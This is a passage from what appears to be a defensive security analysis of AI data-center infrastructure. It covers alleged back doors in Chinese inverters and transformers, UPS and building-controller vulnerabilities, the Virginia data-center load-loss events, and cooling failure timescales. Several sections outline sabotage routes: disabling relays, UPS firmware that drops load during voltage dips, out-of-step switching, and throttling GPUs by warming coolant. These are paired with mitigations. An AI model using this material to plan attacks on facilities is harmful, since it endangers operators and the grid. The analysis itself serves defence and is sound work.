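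The highway note cited federal and state-level reporting, so it may draw on more than the Reuters story. But when Reuters asked about it, the Department of Transportation described it as a summary of public and unclassified reporting. The note is sensible advice to road operators but weak as independent confirmation.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) went further and called the news reports "corroborated" by a Department of Energy report. The agency issued the alert on January 29, nine days after the date of the department's analysis of inverters, but the footnote cites a different document, Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024). That report came out six months before the Reuters story, so it could not have verified it. The department's announcement, *New CESER Report Offers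 Supply Chain Mitigation Strategies for Battery Storage Systems* (2025), describes the report as an assessment of supply chain risks and ways to reduce them.

The railroad agency told railroads to treat inverters and battery management systems as networked OT rather than "passive appliances", which means listing them, separating them from other networks and monitoring their connections. This advice does not depend on the footnote, and the owner of an AI campus could apply it to its UPSs without waiting for proof that a radio is malicious.

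### The inverters that stopped in 2024

In November 2024, half a year before the Reuters story, some American homeowners found that their solar inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working and were displaying an error message. The message apparently concerned units sold outside Deye's arrangement with Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software under its own name. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, wrote of the "unauthorized disabling of inverters" and said the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements.

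BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. It complained that a pop-up message on the inverters wrongly sent owners of other companies' units to Sol-Ark for support, and it offered those owners equivalent inverters at a discount. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, however, Deye said that a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them.

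The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If some inverters kept working because they were offline, then something that arrived over the internet, or a check the inverters made when online, must have stopped the others. In both accounts the motive looks commercial, and neither requires a hidden component, because the inverters had an internet connection their owners knew about and ran the manufacturer's own firmware.

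Deye also seems to have stopped some inverters by accident. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, some German systems stopped feeding in electricity after an automatic firmware update. The update arrived even where owners had blocked a particular internet address with their firewall. Blocking one route is unlikely to keep out a manufacturer that can update a device over several.

Although these incidents involve home equipment, they are better evidence than the Reuters story of what a manufacturer can do. A week before that story, an executive at a leading European inverter company told PV Tech that inverter companies could clearly "switch off the grid if they want to". heise online's *Malicious communication devices discovered in solar inverters in the USA* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office had also warned that Beijing could directly influence an important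 part of Germany's power supply through the internet-connected parts of solar systems.

An AI company that lets a UPS manufacturer monitor and update its batteries over the internet takes the same risk. Cutting that connection would prevent the kind of shutdown that Deye's customers describe, but it wouldn't disable a hidden cellular radio, which doesn't need the owner's network. The company can cut the connection now at little cost, so it makes sense to do that before searching for hidden radios.

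### Back doors in transformers

The claims about transformers are older and go further. Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese components that saboteurs could use as back doors, and they treat it as known that back-door electronics have been installed in Chinese-made transformers. For the second claim, they link to *'A Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, a story from CBN News, the news service of a Christian broadcaster.

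CBN News relies mainly on one engineer and consultant, Joe Weiss. He says the US government found back-door electronics in a Chinese transformer. According to Weiss, this discovery led President Trump to restrict foreign grid equipment in May 2020, and led the Department of Energy to intercept the next large Chinese transformer to arrive at the Port of Houston and take it to Sandia National Laboratories. CBN News cites no document or official to confirm the discovery. It quotes a journalist, Llewellyn King, who asked the department about the transformer and got no comment. King took the silence to mean that "there must be fire". *The Weak Link* (Burke, 2021) told the same story in July, again with Weiss as the expert.

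The seizure itself has more support. ASCF, an advocacy group, says it happened in 2019 and names the manufacturer as Jiangsu Huapeng. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* also gives 2019, and adds that the transformer was on its way to a substation in Colorado and that the reasons for seizing it remain classified.

The accounts differ on which transformer contained the electronics. Weiss says they were found in an earlier transformer and the seizure followed. ASCF says the seized transformer reportedly contained them. *Hidden Threats in Our Power Grid*, a blog post by the security company KnowBe4, supports ASCF's account by quoting Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council. He said that Sandia had found hardware in the transformer that gave somebody in China "the ability" to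 "switch it off".

Saddler's statement is the best evidence for the claim, and it's odd that Harris and Harris link to Weiss instead. Saddler could have seen the laboratory's findings in his post, and he made the statement under his own name. But without those findings, other engineers can't tell what the hardware was, whether it could do what he described, or whether it was a service device that someone interpreted in the worst way. The innocent explanation is sometimes right, as it was for the two inverters that the Department of Energy later cleared.

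A transformer's core runs no software, so any back door would have to be in the sensors, cooling controls or other electronics attached to it. Weiss says the hidden hardware could replace a voltage sensor's reading with a signal from Beijing. False readings can mislead protective equipment, as happened at Natanz, but he does not explain how the signal would reach the transformer.

US intelligence agencies have made a more cautious claim. Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* quotes a National Intelligence Estimate that calls China the leading supplier of advanced components for ultra-high-voltage grids, including transformers, circuit breakers and inverters, and assesses that this "creates cyber vulnerability risks". In that passage, the agencies describe the danger of depending on a rival for equipment and do not mention finding a back door.

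Later writers have repeated the stronger claim. Oligarch Watch quotes the sentence from Harris and Harris as part of "new research" on data centers, although the sentence rests on a four-year-old interview. It also quotes Anthropic, which wrote in July 2025 that people had "periodically identified" back doors in Chinese energy components. Each repetition makes the claim look better established without adding evidence an engineer could check. On the public record, a US agency seized a Chinese transformer, and one former official says the laboratory found a remote switch in it. That is a reason to inspect the electronics on a new transformer, but not enough to conclude that Chinese transformers generally contain back doors.

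### The transformers at Colossus

Using US customs data, Oligarch Watch found that an affiliate of Elon Musk's company xAI had imported at least eight shipments of transformers from China since October 2024. The affiliate manages Colossus, xAI's data center in Tennessee. The shipments totaled 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. Some of the transformers can each handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts.

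The customs records are solid evidence of where xAI bought its transformers, but nobody has reported finding anything wrong with the equipment. Musk had named transformers among the main bottlenecks for AI companies, so a shortage is enough to explain the purchases. xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean manufacturer with some American production. The records do not show how much of the site's power passes through the Chinese units. Oligarch Watch notes that xAI's published risk framework, unlike those of Anthropic and OpenAI, contains no measures for supply chain security. xAI did not respond to Oligarch Watch's request for comment.

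### Restrictions on Chinese equipment

The American restrictions began with transformers. On May 1, 2020, President Trump declared a grid security emergency and banned the purchase of certain foreign power equipment. According to KnowBe4, the Biden administration suspended the ban on its first day in office, January 20, 2021, and later relied on voluntary measures and supply chain reviews. The transformers at Colossus arrived after the suspension.

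In February 2025, two senators introduced a bill that would ban the Department of Homeland Security from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, starting in October 2027. The bill was still in committee when the Reuters story appeared in May. Some utilities were already acting on their own, and two people told Reuters that Florida Power & Light was trying to buy its inverters from outside China.

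Reuters cited an estimate that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe. The manufacturers' council there asked the European Commission for a "toolbox" of measures on inverter security. The EU had general cybersecurity laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive, but DNV thought they covered only some of the risk. Companies meanwhile kept buying Chinese equipment. On May 27, 2025, six days after Green Power Denmark announced its discovery, doi.dk's *China supplies large batteries to Danish power grid despite safety warnings* (2025) reported that large CATL batteries were being connected to the Danish grid. Their owner, Ewii, called the focus on China exaggerated.

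The United States has since gone much further. By late August 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications equipment, had banned new foreign-produced inverters with wireless connections and then extended the ban to those with wired connections, according to pv magazine USA's *All Federal news*. Euclid Power's *Key takeaways from the FCC's inverter restrictions* says the rule covers inverters designed to run in parallel with the grid if they can communicate remotely or even just have an empty slot for a communications device. The rule does not name any manufacturers or models.

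The ban does not depend on whether a product is Chinese or contains a suspicious part. Energy-Storage.news' *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters* reports that an inverter counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States with at least 65 percent American components by value. The ban can therefore also cover inverters from American factories. Industry forecasts suggest that domestic manufacturers will meet only about 40 percent of US demand in 2027. Some importers hoped to bring in inverters without radios and add approved ones later, but that will not work if Euclid Power is right about empty slots.

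The rule also depends on manufacturers' honesty. Euclid Power says that buyers have to use evidence from the manufacturer to determine whether an inverter is covered, and that evidence would not mention an undocumented radio. Regulators can therefore keep out a foreign inverter with a declared internet connection much more easily than one with a secret cellular modem. The rule is still useful, because the Deye case involved a declared connection.

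On AI campuses, the FCC's rule appears to cover large batteries that run in parallel with the grid. The inverter in an ordinary UPS is probably exempt because it supplies the servers and does not run in parallel with the grid, but newer UPSs that can send power back to the grid may be covered. The rule was not written for transformers, chillers or pumps.

Transformers may come under a separate emergency order. On August 27, 2026, pv magazine USA reported that President Trump had banned the purchase, import and installation of grid equipment from designated foreign countries, in terms similar to his 2020 order. The effect on the next data center like Colossus depends on which countries the government designates and whether a transformer inside a private campus counts as grid equipment. Idaho National Laboratory expected American supply chains for batteries and power electronics to take another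 five to ten years to begin to mature, and said owners would have to use the equipment available in the meantime.

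## What could compromised power distribution do to a cluster?

An attacker who controlled a data center's switchgear, relays and UPSs could cut power to an AI cluster, disable the backup so that it fails when the grid does, or expose machines to voltages and currents they cannot withstand. Losing power normally only stops work. Electrical stress can break equipment, but it is harder to cause because the attacker also has to get past protective devices. A ban on foreign equipment reduces the risk of sabotage but does not remove it, because domestic equipment also runs on software that could be compromised.

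### Breakers and relays

The simplest use of compromised switchgear is to open breakers. Cutting the site off from the grid might not stop any servers, because the UPSs and generators would take over. Opening the breakers between the UPSs and the racks would stop the servers at once. Staff can usually operate a breaker by hand, so they could restore power fairly quickly once they had ruled out a real fault and disconnected the controller. A few worn parts might not survive the sudden stop, but most of the cluster should restart.

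A relay can also do harm by failing to act. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that engineers set protective devices so that the one closest to a fault operates first and those upstream wait. If the closest relay fails to respond to a short circuit, one further upstream should still clear it, but later and with more of the site blacked out. During the delay, the fault current heats cables, switchgear and transformer windings, and may ruin them. A disabled relay gives no sign of trouble until a fault occurs, unless staff test it with a simulated one.

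### Backup that fails when the grid does

A compromised UPS could look healthy for months and then drop its load as soon as the grid voltage dipped. Voltage dips are common, so the attacker would not have to cause one. The servers would lose power during a disturbance lasting a small fraction of a second, and the owner might well blame old batteries.

How much one bad uninterruptible power supply (UPS) matters depends on the design. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Centralized UPSs typically carry 2 to 5 megawatts each, so losing one can stop a large part of a building. Rack-level UPSs carry only 3 to 4 kilowatts each. Rotary UPSs use a spinning flywheel to supply power while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

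The failure of a single rack-level unit affects only a few servers. But a 5-megawatt hall would need more than a thousand of these units, probably all of one model, and a flaw in their firmware could stop the hall as completely as the loss of one large UPS.

### Electrical stress

Equipment breaks when voltage, current or timing goes outside the range it can tolerate. Switchgear that connected two alternating-current sources while they were out of step could send a violent surge through both. Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator this way in its Aurora test. Bad firmware in a UPS could in principle damage the UPS, its batteries or the machines it supplies.

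Rack power supplies are closer to the chips, with fewer protective devices in between. A supply that shut down would stop some servers, while one that put out too high a voltage might destroy boards that cost far more than the supply. Overvoltage is the most worrying possibility for the owner of an AI cluster and has the least public evidence behind it. The two best-known studies of data center power equipment examined UPSs and their network cards, not rack power supplies.

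### The Armis and Claroty studies

In March 2022 Armis (2022), which sells device security, announced three flaws in Smart-UPS units from APC, a Schneider Electric subsidiary. Two were in the units' connection to the manufacturer's cloud service. The third was that most models did not properly check whether new firmware came from the manufacturer. Armis said an attacker could use the flaws to take over a UPS remotely, without anyone at the site doing anything.

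APC had sold more than 20 million UPSs, though not all of them are necessarily vulnerable or still in use. According to iTnews' *Head over to the data centre and patch that UPS*, Armis claimed to have set a Smart-UPS on fire remotely in its laboratory. If so, a software flaw can be enough to destroy a UPS. The claim is based on Armis's own account of one device, and Armis did not study the multi-megawatt systems that NERC describes.

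Schneider Electric learned of the flaws in October 2021 and had updates ready when Armis announced the flaws. In a notice to customers, *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), the company said its UPSs met safety standards and had passed tests in which engineers deliberately made components fail. Those tests show what happens when a part breaks, not what happens when firmware drives working parts wrongly. The updates fixed both cloud flaws but only partly fixed the way the UPSs check firmware. Some discontinued models got no update, and Schneider Electric advised owners to replace them.

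Neither company knew of anyone exploiting the flaws, but intruders were already getting into UPSs by easier means. Three weeks after the Armis announcement, CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022) warned that intruders had gained access to various internet-connected models, often with the default username and password. The agency did not say what they had done with that access. It noted that the IT department, building operations, industrial maintenance or an outside contractor may be responsible for a UPS, which may help explain why nobody had changed the passwords.

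The newer study, Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (June 2026), covers equipment found mainly in data centers. It describes two critical flaws in the network cards of Vertiv UPSs, and several more in Trane's Tracer SC+, a widely used building controller that runs cooling equipment. Claroty, which sells security products, warned that exploiting the UPS flaws could mean "complete operational disruption". SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* reports that an attacker who combined the two UPS flaws could reach a UPS remotely and run their own code.

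The team had good evidence about the card but less about the UPS itself. Amir Zaltzman, one of the team's researchers, says in the summary of a conference talk that an attacker could control the entire UPS and shut down servers. He also says the team studied the card without the UPS, which would have cost thousands of dollars and filled a room. A UPS has its own internal controls, and only a test on a complete unit could show how far they would carry out commands from a compromised card. An attacker may not need much control over the UPS to stop the servers, because a UPS normally helps them shut down safely in a power cut. Misusing that function would interrupt the work without damaging equipment.

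Both manufacturers had responded before Claroty published. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) announced fixes on May 20 for the Vertiv cards, which are used worldwide, so owners had more than a year to install them. CISA's *ICSA-26-071-01* (2026) listed five Trane flaws in March. Trane fixed three with a software update, dealt with the fourth by strengthening its cloud service, and gave customers separate instructions for the fifth. CISA knew of no attack that used the Vertiv or Trane flaws.

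All of these flaws look like ordinary programming and design mistakes, and none is evidence of an implant. But a state that can find such mistakes may not need to tamper with equipment at the factory. Isolating the facility network would keep out an attacker who relied on the internet, but Armis listed a USB drive among the ways to install altered firmware on a Smart-UPS, and a visiting technician could bring in such a drive.

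### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid together

An accident in Virginia shows how readily separate data centers can react as one, with no attacker involved.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line failed and caused a permanent fault. Many faults on power lines clear by themselves, so utilities program the lines to reconnect automatically. Automatic equipment reconnected this line several times from each end, and the voltage dipped again each time. NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during them. The utility's protection worked correctly each time.

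About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers, dropped off the grid. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility had disconnected none of them. Most switched because of a common control scheme that counts voltage dips and, if several come close together, moves the site to backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped at once, some 16 seconds after the first fault, and stayed off the grid for hours.

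NERC found many variations in the settings, which came from both the manufacturers' controls and the owners' choices, but the counting scheme was common and its typical values were similar enough for most of the load to disconnect at the same time. Savalia blames the industry's habit of copying designs from campus to campus: "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He thinks no individual setting was wrong. The engineers had protected each building sensibly but had not considered what thousands of similar devices would do together.

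The same thing happened on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which operates the region's grid, another line fault in Northern Virginia led data centers to take 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers, with 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind that PJM has seen. The second group disconnected largely because the first had, so a shared weakness can spread without acting everywhere at once.

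In both years the backup systems worked. Savalia points out that a transfer to backup power counts as "a clean success" inside the building, because the servers keep running. The events are good evidence that data centers behave alike, but they don't show that anyone can make the backup fail. If the same controls had cut power to the servers instead of switching them to batteries, though, computing would have stopped in all those buildings at once.

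Regulators want data centers to stay connected through brief faults. Five of the nine grid operators that Song and colleagues compared already require this, but PJM does not. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to file a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, and PJM expects the rules on staying connected to follow in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent the regulators separate proposals in November 2026.

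These rules should prevent needless disconnections, but they create some work for security staff. Savalia reports that NERC has asked grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings and models of their protective devices. Anyone who stole those files would learn how each campus reacts to a disturbance. He adds that some sites will need changes to manufacturers' firmware. An update that reaches many UPSs at about the same time could spread a mistake or a planted fault to all of them.

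### Why the spares fail too

Spare UPSs protect a site much less if they all share a flaw, because their failures are then no longer independent. Suppose a UPS has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the grid does, and any one unit can carry the whole load. If failures are independent, two units will both fail once in 10,000 grid failures, and three will all fail once in a million.

Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the units share a disabling flaw. The chance of losing them all is then at least 1 in 1,000, however many more the owner buys. The shared flaw is ten times as likely to stop the servers as two independent failures, although it looked like the smaller risk. Engineers call the failure of several units from one shared flaw a common-cause failure.

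Even these odds are too optimistic if an attacker is involved, because the attacker can plant the flaw deliberately and may be able to choose when it takes effect.

Buying UPSs from two manufacturers helps only if the feeds they protect are independent. Both manufacturers may use the same chips or software libraries, one contractor may service both products, and one monitoring system may control both. Owners who can't change their equipment can still install new firmware on one feed's UPSs and run it under load for a few weeks before updating the other's.

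### What keeps an outage from becoming damage

Several protections do not depend on the compromised controller. Fuses are the simplest, but they cannot help with a loss of power or with a harmful voltage that drives too little current to melt them quickly. A mechanical interlock is a physical linkage that prevents two breakers from being closed at the same time. If it links the grid and generator breakers, no command can connect the two sources out of step. Some sites use software instead, which is more flexible but protects less.

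Servers commonly have two power supplies connected to separate feeds, so they can keep running when one feed fails. The supplies also shut themselves off when they overheat or when the incoming voltage is too high or too low, so a fault in an upstream UPS will often shut servers down rather than burn their boards. This protection doesn't help if the power supply itself is compromised, unless the shutoff circuit is separate from the supply's firmware.

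On the available evidence, an attack through power equipment is much more likely to interrupt a cluster than to destroy its chips. Lasting damage is more plausible in the power equipment, especially UPSs, generators and anything a disabled relay would have protected. To reduce the uncertainty about the chips, the owner can ask the manufacturer of the rack power supplies whether a firmware update can change or disable the supplies' overvoltage protection, and have an independent laboratory test the answer.

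## What could compromised cooling and building controllers do?

An attack on a cluster's cooling leaves the chips running and producing heat. An attacker who controlled the pumps, valves or chillers could overheat the cluster within minutes, or within seconds if the coolant stopped moving. Chips that overheat slow down and then switch off, so the usual result would be an interruption. Leaks and dirty coolant can ruin hardware, though dirty coolant takes much longer.

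### From minutes to seconds

Air-cooled data centers cope fairly well with a short loss of cooling. In its presentation *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, says operators can tolerate cooling failures for "minutes rather than seconds". To save money, most data centers connect their servers but not their cooling to a UPS, so a power cut stops the cooling until the generators start, which can take up to a minute. The air warms in that time, but usually not enough to affect the servers.

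Liquid cooling removes heat much faster, but the coolant touching the hot parts can absorb little heat once it stops flowing. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates how long servers would keep working after the coolant pumps lost power. Servers immersed in a tank of fluid would last minutes, sometimes tens of minutes. Servers cooled by cold plates would last 30 to 60 seconds if the coolant boils as it passes through the plates, but only seconds if it stays liquid, as it does in ordinary cold plates. These estimates are based on interviews with manufacturers and operators, not on tests.

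Most liquid-cooled AI clusters use ordinary cold plates, which rely on pumps. If the servers have a UPS but the pumps don't, the chips keep running on batteries during a power cut while the pumps stop until the generators start. Davis and Bizo recommend giving the pumps backup power too. Their advice is about ordinary power cuts, but it would also help against an attacker who had compromised the switchgear but not the cooling.

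### How fast does a rack warm up?

Imagine a rack that draws 120 kilowatts and holds 100 kilograms of water, with nothing removing the heat. This is a realistic load. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives 1,200 watts as the rating of the GPU (the main AI chip) in NVIDIA's GB200, so 72 of them need 86 kilowatts before counting anything else in the rack. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,200 joules. The rate of warming is the power divided by the heat needed to warm all the water by one degree:

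120,000 watts ÷ (100 kg × 4,200 joules per kg per °C) ≈ 0.29°C per second

At that rate the water warms by 10°C in 35 seconds. In a 200-kilowatt rack, the same amount of water would warm that much in 21 seconds. *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* (Davis, 2025) reports that manufacturers were already promising racks that size within a few years.

The calculation describes a failure on the building side, where the rack's pumps keep mixing the water but nothing removes its heat. It leaves out the metal in the servers and pipes, the heat that escapes into the air, and any water elsewhere in the loop, all of which slow the warming. It also assumes pure water, while many operators use a mixture with 25 percent propylene glycol. That mixture holds about 8 percent less heat than water, according to Brandon White, an engineer at the heat-transfer research company HTRI.

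If the pumps stop, the calculation greatly overstates the time available, because most of the 100 kilograms then sits in pipes, where it can't cool anything, and the small amount inside the cold plates heats up quickly. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that a server with eight GPUs, including its metal and water, absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree of warming, about as much as 3 kilograms of water. With eight 1,200-watt GPUs, such a server would warm by 0.8°C a second and reach the 10°C mark in about 12 seconds.

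Even that figure treats the server as one lump at one temperature. A chip is always hotter than its coolant, by an amount that *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) calculates by multiplying the heat by a thermal resistance:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat × thermal resistance

If the thermal resistance is 0.03°C per watt, a 1,200-watt chip runs 36°C hotter than the coolant entering the rack. Slowing a pump reduces the flow, which raises the resistance. If the resistance doubled, the chip would eventually get another 36°C hotter, even if the incoming coolant stayed at the same temperature.

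Vertiv, which makes cooling and backup power equipment, gives the shortest estimates. Its *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a powerful chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second after the pumps lose power. In Vertiv's *DCD AI Week*, a company executive says the fluid next to the servers cannot stop for more than a second. Vertiv has an interest in selling backup power for pumps, but its figures are not far from Davis and Bizo's estimate of a few seconds.

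None of these estimates leaves time for a person to respond. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) similarly calculates that a 5-kilowatt computing unit in space would use up a 25°C temperature margin in about a minute. It recommends cutting the power within a few seconds, because moving the work to another machine would take too long.

### Why the chips usually survive

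NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, describes several stages of protection against overheating in the manual for its GPU monitoring tool. When a GPU passes its maximum operating temperature, software lowers its clock speed. If it gets hotter, the hardware cuts the speed by half or more, and at a still higher temperature the GPU shuts down. A slower chip produces less heat and one that is off produces none, so these measures remove most of the danger to the chip.

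These protections use the GPU's own temperature readings, which a compromised BMS cannot change. To disable them, an attacker would also have to alter the GPU's firmware or find some other way into the servers, which makes the attack much harder.

Chips also normally run below the temperature at which they slow down. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) says NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, slows down at about 85°C, and reports that air-cooled AI chips typically run at 50 to 72°C. That leaves a margin of 13 to 35°C. If the water warmed by 0.29°C a second and the chips warmed at the same rate, they would start to slow down after 45 seconds to two minutes. Newer liquid-cooled chips may have a different margin.

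Some hardware could still fail. Davis and Bizo list slowdown, shutdown and chip damage as possible results of losing coolant, but do not say how often chips are damaged. Vertiv warns that shutting down saves the chip, but memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection. GPU memory has some protection, because NVIDIA's manual gives it a separate temperature limit, above which software slows the memory down. Regulators and storage are a greater concern, and an owner could ask the server manufacturer what happens to them after the GPUs shut down.

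The interruption may be large because many servers share the same pumps. Davis notes that AI training can continue from a checkpoint after losing individual servers. Losing a whole row of racks at once is harder to work around, since few clusters keep that many spare servers.

### Slow overheating

An attacker could keep the coolant slightly too warm instead of stopping it, so that chips slow down under heavy load. Chips in a large training run regularly wait for each other's results, so a few slow ones can hold up thousands.

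Staff have a good chance of noticing that heat is slowing the GPUs, but finding the cause would be harder. NVIDIA's monitoring tool records how long heat has kept each GPU below its normal speed, regardless of what the BMS shows.

Frequent temperature swings may also shorten the hardware's life. Davis and Bizo say steadier temperatures should, in theory, make liquid-cooled servers more reliable, though they found little data to confirm it. An attacker who caused such swings would remove that benefit, but nobody has published enough to estimate how much sooner the servers would fail.

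### Leaks and condensation

A water leak inside a server can do more damage than a failed pump. Davis and Bizo say a leak affects the server immediately, and the short circuits typically mean the hardware must be completely replaced. Water may also reach other servers in the rack, and staff will probably have to shut down everything on the same coolant loop while they repair the leak. The likelihood of a leak is low to moderate, and it rises with the number of tube connections and the frequency of maintenance. Some cooling systems keep the coolant below the surrounding air pressure, so a crack lets air in instead of letting water out.

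*ACS cold plate leak detection and intervention*, guidance from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, recommends having a way to detect leaks and act on them, although it says they are likely to be rare. In NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, a small controller in each server tray detects leaks inside the tray, and the BMS monitors the rest of the rack and the row. If the BMS detects a leak in a rack, it cuts power to that rack and closes that rack's coolant valves. If the leak is at row level, it cuts power to every rack in the row and stops the row's CDU.

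Stopping a row of servers when a leak is detected protects live electronics from water, but it also gives the BMS a legitimate way to shut them down. A false alarm, whether from a bad sensor or a compromised controller, would interrupt the work without any overheating. NVIDIA expects some false alarms and tells operators to send someone to inspect the equipment, which takes time. It would be worse if the BMS failed to respond to a real leak. The tray controllers would still detect leaks inside the servers, but not a leaking pipe above them.

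Condensation can put water on electronics without a leak. If coolant makes a pipe or cold plate colder than the dew point, moisture from the air collects on it. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* uses 27°C as a typical temperature for coolant leaving the CDU. That is well above the dew point in most data halls, so a controller would have to make the coolant much colder to cause condensation. Chillers can do that, but a site that cools its water only with outside air could do it only in cool weather. A separate humidity sensor near the pipes would help detect the problem.

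### Poor coolant quality

The channels in a cold plate are very narrow, so clean coolant matters. IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* lists corrosion, microbial growth, scale (mineral deposits from hard water) and fouling as common problems that can disrupt a system or shut it down. ICT Today (2025) notes that impurities can also clog cold plates. A partly blocked plate leaves its chip hotter than its neighbors.

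Bad workmanship can cause the same trouble. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong* describes a bulletin from a technical committee of ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers. Welding and grinding damage the protective film on stainless steel. Unless the contractor cleans and treats the metal afterwards, iron gets into the coolant and fouls the cold plates. The bulletin also warns about air trapped in the pipes.

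The BMS usually has little control over coolant quality, which depends much more on the people who fill the loop, treat the water and replace the filters. Deliberate contamination is therefore mainly a risk from contractors and insiders, and it could easily be mistaken for careless installation. But bad coolant, unlike altered firmware, is easy to test for, because staff can send a sample to a laboratory independent of the company that maintains the loop.

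### How building controllers are connected

Many building controllers carry out commands from any device that can reach them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*, which describes work by the internet-scanning company Censys, explains that most low-level automation protocols have no authentication, so controllers that use them do not check who sent a command. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, explains in *An Invisible Attack Surface* that engineers developed BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment, in the late 1980s to let products from different manufacturers work together, not to keep intruders out. An attacker on a network that uses such protocols may not need a programming flaw like those Claroty found in Trane's building controller.

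TrendAI says the easiest way to give a manufacturer remote access is to make the controller reachable at a fixed internet address, without a secure connection such as a virtual private network (VPN). Facilities staff may use a separate business internet line that the IT department doesn't know about, and the data center's firewalls cannot protect equipment on that line. Newer controllers increase the exposure because many have built-in web servers and some can send data straight to a cloud service, according to Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*.

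Many operators say they keep their OT behind an air gap. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (June 2026) says the gap "is often crossed" so that staff can share data for reporting, management or maintenance, using USB drives, links between programs, and VPNs. John O'Brien, who wrote it, says physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites. He does not say how many operators this describes, so it is an experienced analyst's view of the industry rather than a measured rate.

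Operators of AI clusters have a new reason to connect the two sides. O'Brien describes a trial in March 2026 in which AI software from Phaidra adjusted the cooling of GB200 clusters before they became too hot. The companies involved reported 75 to 80 percent fewer temperature spikes. The software responded in under ten seconds, while a CDU working alone took three to five minutes. If the software fails, the CDU goes back to controlling itself. O'Brien thinks the system probably needs a constant two-way connection between the racks and the CDU's controller, and he says security still gets too little attention in such projects.

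### TrendAI's survey of exposed controllers

TrendAI tried to count the industrial and building controllers near American data centers that are reachable from the internet. It took the locations of 1,063 data centers from a map that Business Insider had compiled from public records. It then used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for controllers within one kilometer of each one. After removing duplicates, decoys and doubtful results, it counted 6,300 exposed devices, more than 80 percent of which used one of two building-automation protocols. TrendAI did not itself connect to any of the devices.

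| First permit issued | Data centers | With exposed devices nearby | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 2010 to 2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2016 to 2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% |
| 2021 onward | 327 | 43 | 13.1% |

TrendAI suggests that companies now build too quickly to secure their controllers properly, and that newer equipment comes ready for remote access. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for them because the devices' locations were unknown.

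Shodan estimates a device's location from its internet provider's records, which may list a whole block of addresses at one place, often a city center. The 6,300 devices appear at only 82 points on the map, with 925 at a single point. In TrendAI's example, a controller in Manhattan and another in the Bronx might both appear to be at City Hall.

A data center therefore counts as exposed if it is within a kilometer of one of these points. If several new data centers are near the same point, all of them count, even if every controller registered there belongs to an office or a school across town. The rise from 4.9 to 13.1 percent may reflect where companies have built data centers more than how they connect their chillers.

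TrendAI admits that it cannot link a device to a particular building. It argues that this strengthens its finding because an attacker would come across the devices anyway, but controlling an air conditioner in a nearby office does not give an attacker control of a data center's cooling. TrendAI also calls its count a lower bound because the map leaves out smaller data centers, but location errors mean the true number near data centers could be higher or lower than the count.

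Sixteen of the devices came from Vertiv or its Liebert brand, which make cooling and power equipment for data centers. Some may well belong to a data center on the map, though offices and hospitals with their own server rooms buy the same products. To measure exposure properly, someone would have to ask the operators which internet addresses their controllers use and check those addresses.

### What would still apply on an isolated campus

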